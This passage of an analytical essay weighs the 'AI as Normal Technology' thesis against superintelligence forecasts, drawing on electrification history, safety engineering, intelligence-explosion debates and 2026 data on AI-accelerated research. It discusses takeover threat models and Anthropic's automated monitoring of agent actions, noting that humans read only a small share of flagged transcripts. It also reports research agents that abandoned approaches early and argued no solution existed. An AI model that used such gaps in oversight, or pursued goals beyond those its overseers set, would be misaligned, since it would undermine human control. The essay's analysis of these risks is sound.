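| 1883 | Probably the first use to drive factory machinery |
| 1889 | Well under 0.5 percent of mechanical power |
| 1899 | About 5 percent |
| 1904 | About 11 percent |
| 1920 | Electricity has overtaken steam as the main source |
| 1929 | About 78 percent |

The productivity gains came late. According to Devine, manufacturing output per hour grew 12 percent between 1909 and 1919 and 72 percent between 1919 and 1929. The economist Paul David found that the later surge was strongly associated with unit drive.

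In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that computers were about as far along as electric motors had been around 1900, and that large gains would come only after firms reorganised. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), he added that such transitions typically take decades and that a good result is not guaranteed.

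He also describes how offices in the 1980s first used personal computers for whatever required the least reorganisation. Staff produced better-looking reports and presentations, while the structure of their work hardly changed. An office that uses a chatbot mainly to polish emails is doing much the same.

### How far the comparison goes

David did not think electricity had to set the timetable for computers. In *Computer and Dynamo*, an earlier version of the argument, he warned that the comparison has many limitations if people take it literally.

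One limitation of the comparison with electricity is that factories waited partly because the technology was immature, not only because organisations are slow. Before 1885, motors usually had less than one horsepower. In the early 1890s, steam was still cheaper for plants that needed a lot of power. David dates the main components of a universal electricity supply to about 1902 or 1903, so electricity was immature for roughly 20 of the 46 years between 1883 and 1929. The remaining quarter of a century still supports a timescale of decades, but a shorter one than the full period suggests. AI companies also sell to customers who already have computers and internet connections, whereas electricity companies had to build their networks.

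David used growth rates to defend the comparison between computers and electricity, which some commentators had dismissed because they assumed computers had spread much faster. Between 1899 and 1914, the power of motors on the factory floor, as a share of all mechanical drive, grew by 26.2 percent a year. Between 1979 and 1997, computers' share of equipment services grew by 26.4 percent a year. The rates are close, but the computer figure includes quality improvements, while the motor figure counts only horsepower.

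Another objection, from Jack Triplett, was that computer prices had fallen far faster than electricity prices. David cites an estimate that the real price of computer services fell 7.9 percent a year from 1987 to 1993, compared with 7.0 percent a year for electric power from 1899 to 1948. But he finds it odd to compare such different periods. From 1892 to 1902, when electricity was at a similarly early stage, its real price fell only 1.3 percent a year, so Triplett's objection still has some force. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) also saw the two eras as similar, though electricity spread across industries faster and more evenly, and the price of information technology fell much faster.

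*AI and the Two Margins of Work* compares technologies by the time from breakthrough to first usable product, which it puts at 14 years for electricity and six for both computing and AI. The electricity figure ends with the Niagara transmission line of 1896, but Devine reports that 250 of engineer Frank Sprague's motors were running in American cities by late 1886. If those count as usable products, electricity took between four and seven years, about the same as AI, so the apparent acceleration depends on which product is counted as the first.

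Other cases give mixed support. They match the dynamo's long delay better than the size and length of the gains that followed it. According to IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's gains came only after 1830 and were smaller than people had believed, because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. That fits the thesis well, but information technology is a harder case. US productivity growth did speed up in the late 1990s, as David had hoped, but Paul Krugman pointed out in June 2026 that the boom ended early. He also thinks the great postwar boom deserves equal weight, and radical new technologies did not drive that one.

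### Determinism and its critics

Historians and sociologists of technology have argued against determinism for decades, in much the same terms as Narayanan and Kapoor. Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman collected examples in *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985). In one, Ruth Schwartz Cowan explains why American kitchens have electric refrigerators that hum instead of silent gas ones. Gas refrigerators worked, but General Electric and other large companies had far more money to develop and promote electric models.

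The example shows that business decisions affected which refrigerator design won, but not that anyone could have kept refrigeration out of American homes. Similarly, companies' choices may determine which kind of AI spreads without giving society much control over whether AI spreads.

The political theorist Langdon Winner offers less straightforward support. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he argued that some technologies require particular political arrangements. A country with atomic bombs, for example, needs a rigid chain of command to control them, even if it is otherwise a democracy. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he described how people adjust their aims to suit the systems they have built. Winner blamed much of this on people's failure to pay attention, so he did not think it inevitable. But if he was right, AI will change institutions while they are shaping it.

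David Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old* (2006) comes closest to the essay's emphasis on diffusion. Edgerton complains that histories of technology concentrate on invention and neglect use. For example, the German army of the Second World War is famous for its tanks but depended on huge numbers of horses. He also wants historians to judge a technology against the alternatives people would otherwise have used. By that standard, electricity's contribution to a factory is only what it added beyond what improved steam power would have provided, which is harder to measure than motors and horsepower.

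The publisher Tim O'Reilly noticed another resemblance, to Stewart Brand's "pace layers", the idea that a society's fashions and commerce change quickly while its governance and culture change slowly and provide stability. The metaphor matches the four stages but doesn't help to estimate how slowly the slow layers will change.

### Two traditions in safety engineering

The history of electric motors is of little help in understanding loss of control over a machine, so Narayanan and Kapoor turn partly to system safety. Leading writers in that field disagree about how much control is possible.

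Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The book is about systems whose parts interact in ways nobody fully foresees, and where trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) applied his framework to AI.

By "normal", Perrow meant that people should expect major accidents in such systems, even if each one is rare. If 200 systems each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major accident in any year, the chance of at least one accident over ten years is about 86 percent. AI could be normal in both Perrow's sense and Narayanan and Kapoor's, in which case people should still expect major accidents.

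Perrow also thought that extra safeguards can make matters worse, because they add parts that may interact with the rest. He wanted societies to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Someone who applied his reasoning to the most dangerous AI systems might well propose a ban, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

Perrow's work also offers them some help. How quickly trouble spreads depends on how people use a system. If someone reads a chatbot's draft letter the next day, there is time to catch a mistake, but there is no time to do so when agents trade with one another in milliseconds. Perrow's theory explains why circuit breakers and a day's delay on payments, which slow things down, may protect people better than another monitoring program would.

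Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is more hopeful. In her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*, she treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the software mistook a vibration from the unfolding legs for touchdown and switched off the engines too early. The sensors and the software both did what their specifications required, but the engineers had not allowed for how the two would interact.

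Leveson insists that reliability and safety are different properties. This distinction counts against treating misalignment as a reliability problem, since an agent can follow an incomplete specification perfectly and still do great damage. But her idea of control extends beyond the machine to managers, regulators and legislators, which is very close to Narayanan and Kapoor's approach.

Control at those levels needs timely feedback. A forum post on loss of control, also called *Engineering a Safer World*, quotes Leveson's warning that standards can take years to develop and may lag behind current technology. In the economic half of the thesis, slow institutions give people time to adapt, but in Leveson's framework the same slowness can cause accidents. A regulator that takes five years to write a rule delays a hospital's use of AI, but also leaves a laboratory without that rule in the meantime.

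### People and their tools

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership between people and machines in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He had tracked his own working day and found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time on preparation, such as finding information and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do that work while people set goals, asked questions and judged the results, a role similar to that of Narayanan's crane operator.

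Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He cited an estimate that machines might solve important military problems on their own by 1980, which would leave about 15 years to use the partnership. He added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500", and was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future. His view is closer to Weston and Foerster's plan, in which people and AI work together on the way to superintelligence, than to Narayanan's hope that people with AI will stay ahead.

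Douglas Engelbart, later known for inventing the computer mouse, came nearer to Narayanan's position in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He argued that what people can do depends on their training, language, tools and methods working together as a system. To show the effect of a bad tool, he tied a pencil to a brick and had people write with it. Their writing became slower and messier. Like Narayanan's visitor from the ancient past, the demonstration shows that tools matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how much the brain matters.

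Engelbart also wanted his researchers to use their tools to build better tools, a strategy he called bootstrapping. Engineers who use coding agents to develop the next AI model are doing what he recommended. So augmentation and self-improvement can be parts of the same process, and keeping people involved does not guarantee that the process will be slow.

### Earlier doubts about an intelligence explosion

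In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because a system that improves its own design also gets better at improving it. Hanson answered that growth had come from many small innovations across the economy, which firms copy and trade.

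Narayanan and Kapoor's picture resembles Hanson's, but his argument does not support slow change. Farming and industry had each greatly accelerated economic growth, and Hanson thought another such change might make the world economy double within weeks or months. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one project would leave everyone else behind.

Later events partly supported both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Several companies compete at the front of AI development and spend huge sums, which fits Hanson's account. But these companies' models acquired a wide range of skills from general learning methods, which Yudkowsky had emphasized more than Hanson had.

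Kelly's *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) attacked five assumptions behind the fear of a superhuman AI. He argued that intelligence has no single scale and that a mind that does everything cannot match specialised ones. The latter claim has held up poorly, since general-purpose models such as Claude now write software and have helped to solve famous mathematical problems. Kelly also argued that intelligence must have a limit because nothing physical is infinite, and asked why humans might not already have reached it. But the limit could be far above human intelligence, just as the speed of light is finite but about a million times the speed of an airliner.

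Kevin Kelly's best argument is against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can work out how a cell ages just by reading everything ever written about cells. Experiments on living things take time, and a simulation runs faster than reality only because it leaves something out. Narayanan later made a very similar point about clinical trials. The argument still holds in medicine, but it does not apply to mathematics, where a proof needs no experiment.

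Kelly grants that AI could speed up science by picking out the most promising ideas. Suppose one of ten candidate drugs works and a laboratory can test one a year. The laboratory would need five and a half years on average to find the right drug by testing in random order, but only one year if an AI always chose correctly. Each trial would still take a year, but the search would be more than five times as fast.

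François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, came even closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that a person's abilities come mostly from civilisation, and that a brain can do little without a suitable body, environment and culture. He also pointed out that science already improves its own tools, yet advances at a roughly steady pace even though the resources devoted to it have grown exponentially.

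Yudkowsky replied within days with the comparison to chimpanzees, which suggests that the brain also matters a good deal. Chollet's observation about science doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion either. If steady progress requires an exponentially growing research workforce, a workforce of AI systems that grew much faster could speed up progress, at least where experiments were not the main obstacle.

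### What the thesis adds

Kelly and Chollet argued that intelligence alone would not transform the world, but they did not study where a new model would meet resistance in a hospital or a law firm. Diffusion researchers studied such resistance closely, but not for machines that might act against their owners. Narayanan and Kapoor's main contribution is to combine these two lines of work and derive a policy from them.

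"AI as Normal Technology" also gets the least support from its sources for this combination of ideas. Ding, Rogers and David give good reasons to expect slow economic change, but none of them studied a technology that could look for ways around the obstacles in its path. Perrow, who thought hardest about systems that escape control, was very pessimistic about them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want to measure change while it is happening, whereas David could date the turning points of electrification only by looking back 60 years later. In September 2025, they announced plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system that would identify when agents had crossed the capability thresholds for transforming a particular field. They consider crossing such thresholds necessary for large effects but not always sufficient.

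## The premises of the two worldviews compared

The two sides often argue about dates when they disagree about causes. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the *AI 2027* team kept asking them what the world would look like in 2027. When they answered that it would look much like 2025, the team asked about 2035 and 2045, and considered the lack of scenarios a weakness of their thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such scenarios make sense only to people who already hold the superintelligence worldview. They see each worldview as a set of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence that support one another. Listing the assumptions separately makes it easier to see where the worldviews conflict.

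### The two arguments

The normal technology thesis has roughly five premises:

1. AI changes society when people build products with it, adopt them and reorganise around them.
2. Many of the obstacles to this lie outside AI systems, so a better system does not remove them.
3. A capable system gains power only if people give it access, and they can limit its access without getting its goals right.
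4. People who use AI can stay ahead of AI acting alone, so they can keep making the important decisions.
5. Earlier general-purpose technologies are a good guide to AI.

The conclusion is that AI's largest effects will take decades and that people can keep control without drastic policies.

The superintelligence worldview answers the same five questions differently:

1. What AI can do determines how it changes society, because a capable enough system can also build the products and plan the reorganisation.
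2. The limits that matter most lie inside AI systems. AI research can remove them, and will do so quickly once AI does the research.
3. A system far more capable than people can gain power that nobody meant to give it.
4. Such a system would act on goals of its own, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that those goals suit people.
5. No earlier technology did research or pursued goals, so the history of technology is a poor guide.

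The conclusion is that the goals of the first such systems will decide the outcome, perhaps within a few years.

Some of these premises conflict less than they seem to. Both sides accept that someone has to turn a model into products and reorganise work around them, but they disagree about whether AI could do this. Both also accept that clinical trials take time, but only Narayanan and Kapoor think that such obstacles set the overall pace of change.

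The two worldviews disagree more sharply about power. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviews the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano gives a one in three chance that, unless developers slow down, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He argues that people could have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect the most capable systems to need long experience in the outside world, which would give people time to notice what the systems can do.

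The superintelligence argument requires all of its premises to be true. If a reader gave each of the first four an 80 percent chance, assuming that the ones before it were true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 percent. Although that is a modest probability, it is frightening when the outcome is a catastrophe. But showing that one premise is false would not establish the normal technology thesis, because AI could transform the economy within five years and still do exactly what people told it to.

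### Same forecast, different premises

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a November conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI by using fixed computing power and roughly fixed data more and more efficiently. Each gain speeds up further research, until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent.

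Erdil and Narayanan would both bet against an intelligence explosion by 2029, but for different reasons. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that the feedback would continue for long, while Narayanan relies more on obstacles outside the laboratory. If a company showed that its algorithms were improving ten times as fast on the same chips, Erdil would have to change his forecast a great deal, but Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 account implies that they would not have to change theirs much.

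People who share premises can still disagree about dates. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, accepts the same mechanism but allows more time, expecting AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. If neither development happens in 2027, that would count against Kokotajlo's forecast more than Patel's, but it would not refute the mechanism that both rely on.

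### Recursive self-improvement

The premise about where AI's limits lie is the most open to challenge, because recursive self-improvement (RSI) would test it directly. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said RSI was a crux for Scott Alexander but not for them. They argued that better technical design could not overcome the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. They also thought the field was nowhere near RSI, and that AI researchers might be worse than other scientists at finding new paradigms.

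In a footnote to the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved."

This is hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with treating RSI as secondary. RSI might not refute the thesis by itself, but it would be a sign that they had misjudged how AI advances. Suppose they had given the thesis a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and considered RSI three times as likely if the thesis is wrong as if it is right. News of RSI should then raise that chance to about 43 percent. A change that large would make RSI worth close attention even if it is not a crux.

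Kapoor and colleagues now put recursive self-improvement first on the research agenda of their new lab, STABL. They write that they take it seriously "precisely because our model of progress differs" from the one behind most forecasts of it, and that they want early warning of its effects.

The guide's claim about bottlenecks is weakest when applied to building AI. There is plenty of evidence that hospitals and law firms are slow to deploy AI, but it is less clear what a laboratory needs from outside to build a better model. It may need more chips, data from real use, and time for experiments, though a rich company can buy the chips and pay people to produce data. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need evidence about research itself, which they set out to collect.

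### The rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, 2026) tested whether an agent could carry out a research project from start to finish. In most earlier tests, agents had to improve a fixed score, which leaves out choosing what to try and judging whether it worked. Some developers had instead sent AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances, and the reviewers are unreliable. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

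Kirgis and colleagues used what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave it to an agent that could not look up the answer. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model have changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who had spent months on each question then graded the agent's paper.

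The graders rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on changing data got a 1. The agents had reviewed the literature, done all the engineering, repaired faulty machines and run hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The graders also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

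The agents failed at deciding what to do next. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within fourteen hours based on small experiments, and spent the remaining days arguing that no good detector could exist. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections the human graders later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

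Two rejections are too few to show how often agents would fail. Even if agents could write an acceptable paper on three-quarters of such questions, they would fail on both of two randomly chosen questions about 6 percent of the time. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30 percent chance that an agent's paper would reach a weak acceptance, so the result should not have surprised them. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. The logs are better evidence than the number of rejections, because they show the same mistakes in both projects. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent made most of the same mistakes, though it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

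Earlier tests support the same conclusion. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts on AI research tasks with short time limits, but worse on those with long ones. Reviewers also rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas, but the advantage disappeared once experts carried out the ideas.

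Kirgis and colleagues say that members of their core team are known for doubting that RSI will soon lead to a runaway superintelligence, and that this could have affected the study's design. They published the reviews, and the logs where they could, so that others can check their work. They could not test the strongest model available because Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research. Newer models have come out since.

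One of their findings supports the superintelligence worldview. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, although one outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. If the stricter reviewers can tell good research from bad, a developer could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers, and AI would learn judgement through practice, as it does other skills. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but cannot tell whether these reviewers recognised poor work or simply rejected everything, since both papers were poor.

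### Anthropic's figures in both arguments

Anthropic's figures suggest much faster change. The company said in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, Infobae reported in October 2026 (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). Daily code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter, up from eight times in the second. Anthropic had cautioned in *When AI builds itself* that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

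A more direct measure is Anthropic's estimate, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of the work was automated. "Led" means that AI did most of the work from general instructions while people supervised. AI at least collaborated in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of it was done without people.

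Neither measure shows whether Anthropic's models are improving faster, so an outside assessment matters more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work with access to internal data and staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

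Both sides can fit these figures into their arguments:

| Evidence | Reading from the normal technology thesis | Reading from the superintelligence worldview |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions | Coding was only part of the job, and people still choose the goals and answer for the result | People have almost stopped doing a large part of AI research |
| Claude led 26% of research and development, up from under 1% | People supervised all of it | At this rate little will be left for people within a year |
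| Models improved about twice as fast | A huge increase in code produced a modest gain, on tasks that are easy to check | Better models speed up the work on the next ones |

The growth in Claude's share is the figure that fits worst with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that automation inside AI companies would grow gradually. The share rose from 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, which most people would not call gradual. If it followed an S-curve through those two points, it would reach about 92 percent in February 2027, but two points are a poor basis for a curve, and the remaining work is probably harder to automate.

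The rejected papers are consistent with Anthropic's figures. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could run a whole project alone, and Anthropic says none of its work happens that way. At Anthropic, experienced researchers can supply the judgement the agents lacked. AI can therefore speed up research a good deal before it can replace researchers. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that progress in AI may not depend on the kind of open-ended research they tested.

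Cotra (2026) argues for the more alarming reading in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

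She then asks how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power. If algorithms account for a share *a* of normal progress and now improve *m* times as fast, while computing power grows as before, progress as a whole speeds up by

(1 − *a*) + *a* × *m*

*AI 2027* assumes that algorithms account for half of AI progress, so they have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so tripling the pace through labour alone takes nine times (3²) as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and she estimates that roughly ten times as much labour is needed. That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally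 report.

Cotra finds this alarming because she expects researchers to speed up further as the models improve. If progress stayed at twice the old rate, the next year would bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the rate also doubled every three months, it would bring seven and a half years' worth. She says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Narayanan could use the same formula to argue the opposite. A tenfold increase in labour only doubled the rate of progress, and making researchers a hundred times as productive would raise it to just 5.5 times the old rate. If some experiments take a fixed time, Amdahl's law sets a firmer limit. But a threefold gain in algorithms would mean that such experiments took up at most a third of the original research time. The most useful thing to measure next is probably whether research has a hard limit of this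 kind. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year.

All of this evidence concerns what happens inside one company. It bears on how fast capability can rise, but Narayanan and Kapoor say their economic forecast does not depend on that speed. The evidence is much more worrying for safety, because a laboratory that improves its models twice as fast has half as long to test controls for each new level of capability.

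People also play only a small part in Anthropic's existing controls. 凤凰网 reports that the company's automatic system blocked about one in 47,000 agent actions in August. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people look at roughly the 50 most urgent. This is an example of the oversight Narayanan and Kapoor favour, which uses little human time, but it means people read only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts.

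### Is there a coherent middle position?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a middle ground between their essay and *AI 2027* is surprisingly hard to find. They warned that mixing the two risks producing "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They concluded that if they were wrong, they were more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

Some mixtures of the two worldviews' premises are incoherent. For example, a person can't consistently hold that AI will soon be able to overcome every obstacle to its own adoption and that those obstacles will delay its effects for decades. But five questions with two answers each allow 32 combinations, and the two worldviews are only two of them. To rule out all the others, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that each answer depends heavily on the rest.

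In their guide to "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one set and reject the other. Derek Thompson does roughly that when he accepts slow economic change but still wants extraordinary government action on safety. An economist could also coherently hold the opposite combination, expecting AI to take over most office work within ten years because companies find it cheap and easy to install, but thinking that ordinary engineering can keep it under control.

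STABL's chart has one axis for taking AI's potential seriously and another for taking the bottlenecks seriously, and it also leaves room for intermediate positions. The technological determinists' corner contains many AI company chiefs, who predict a century of progress within a few years, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who mainly want to slow AI down. Defenders of existing institutions are in the opposite corner. Kapoor and colleagues think these defenders identify real bottlenecks but too often end the discussion there, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

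On this chart, STABL's position is a middle way between worshipping the technology and protecting the status quo. This fits the guide's suggestion that "AI as normal technology" may already be the moderate view some readers want. But STABL's position is not a middle way between the normal technology thesis and *AI 2027*. The chart allows for one, which would fall partway along the bottleneck axis. Someone who held it might expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks caused by skill shortages and poor management, but not those caused by clinical trials.

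However, it has no axis for control. Christiano, who fears a takeover, could share the determinist corner with a company chief who expects cures. "Taking bottlenecks seriously" is also ambiguous. Kokotajlo and his co-authors included slow military procurement in *AI 2027*, but they thought that a capable enough AI would eventually get past such bottlenecks.

Erdil holds a middle position that seems coherent. His median date for full automation is 2040, far from Kokotajlo's forecast but also far from that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. His doubts about a software-only singularity also put the limits on progress in a different place. The limits may be computing power and data, which are outside the software but still within the AI industry, where companies can remove them by spending money. On that view, progress depends more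 on how fast the industry builds data centres than on how fast hospitals reform.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a 20 percent chance of an explosion is only uncertainty about which worldview is right, since a reader who gives one worldview 80 percent and the other 20 percent has not mixed their premises. But such uncertainty is also a middle position, and the one that matters most for policy. A homeowner can buy insurance without deciding whether the house will burn down. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that even the lower one justified a serious plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty. Erdil nevertheless thinks it is too early to pause AI development, so people who share a sense of urgency can still favour different policies.

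### If AI can do everything people can

theahura thinks that most of these distinctions are unnecessary. He argued in September 2026 that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will be able to do everything a person can, but better. He supports this with a short proof. Some number of jobs exist. If AI does a job better than a person, AI will end up doing it. AI can do everything better. So AI takes all the existing jobs, and if that creates new ones, it takes those as well.

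He allows one exception. AI can't be human, so some customers will pay extra for things that people make, as tourists do for hand-carved souvenirs. He considers this too small a part of the economy to matter.

The proof relies as much on the claim that better AI will replace workers as on claims about AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that claim about adoption, even for very good AI. For example, a state may require human judges, and voters may keep that rule however well AI decides cases. The proof also gives no dates. If each industry took 30 years to hand over its work to AI, theahura could be right about the economy's eventual state while Narayanan and Kapoor were right about what happens to everyone working today.

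The price of AI also matters. Suppose an hour of AI time can produce research worth $1,000 or bookkeeping worth $60, while a person can do bookkeeping worth $30 an hour. AI is better at both, but as long as computing power is scarce, its owner would lose $940 by moving an hour of it from research to bookkeeping, so a firm has good reason to hire the person. If computing power became so plentiful that an extra hour of AI cost ten cents, the person could not compete at any wage above five cents an hour. theahura expects AI to become almost free, and his conclusion also depends on this.

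If he is right about AI's abilities, the claim that people with AI will stay ahead of AI alone would be false in any useful sense, because people would add nothing to the result. History would also be a poor guide to employment, since displaced workers in the past moved to tasks that machines could not do. Obstacles caused by scarce skills, such as a shortage of engineers who can install AI in a hospital, would shrink or vanish.

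Other premises of the normal technology thesis would still hold. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years would still take five years. Laws would still forbid some uses until legislators changed them, and owners could still refuse to hand over their companies. History would still be a useful guide to how slowly institutions give up authority. Delays and the need for permission would matter more as lack of skill became less of an obstacle.

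The proof about jobs would leave the premise about power unresolved. A system that can do everything people can do could also find security flaws and persuade officials, so withholding access from it would be harder, but it might not want that access. An AI could surpass people at every task and still have no goals beyond the ones its users set. In that case, theahura would be right about jobs and Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong about extinction.
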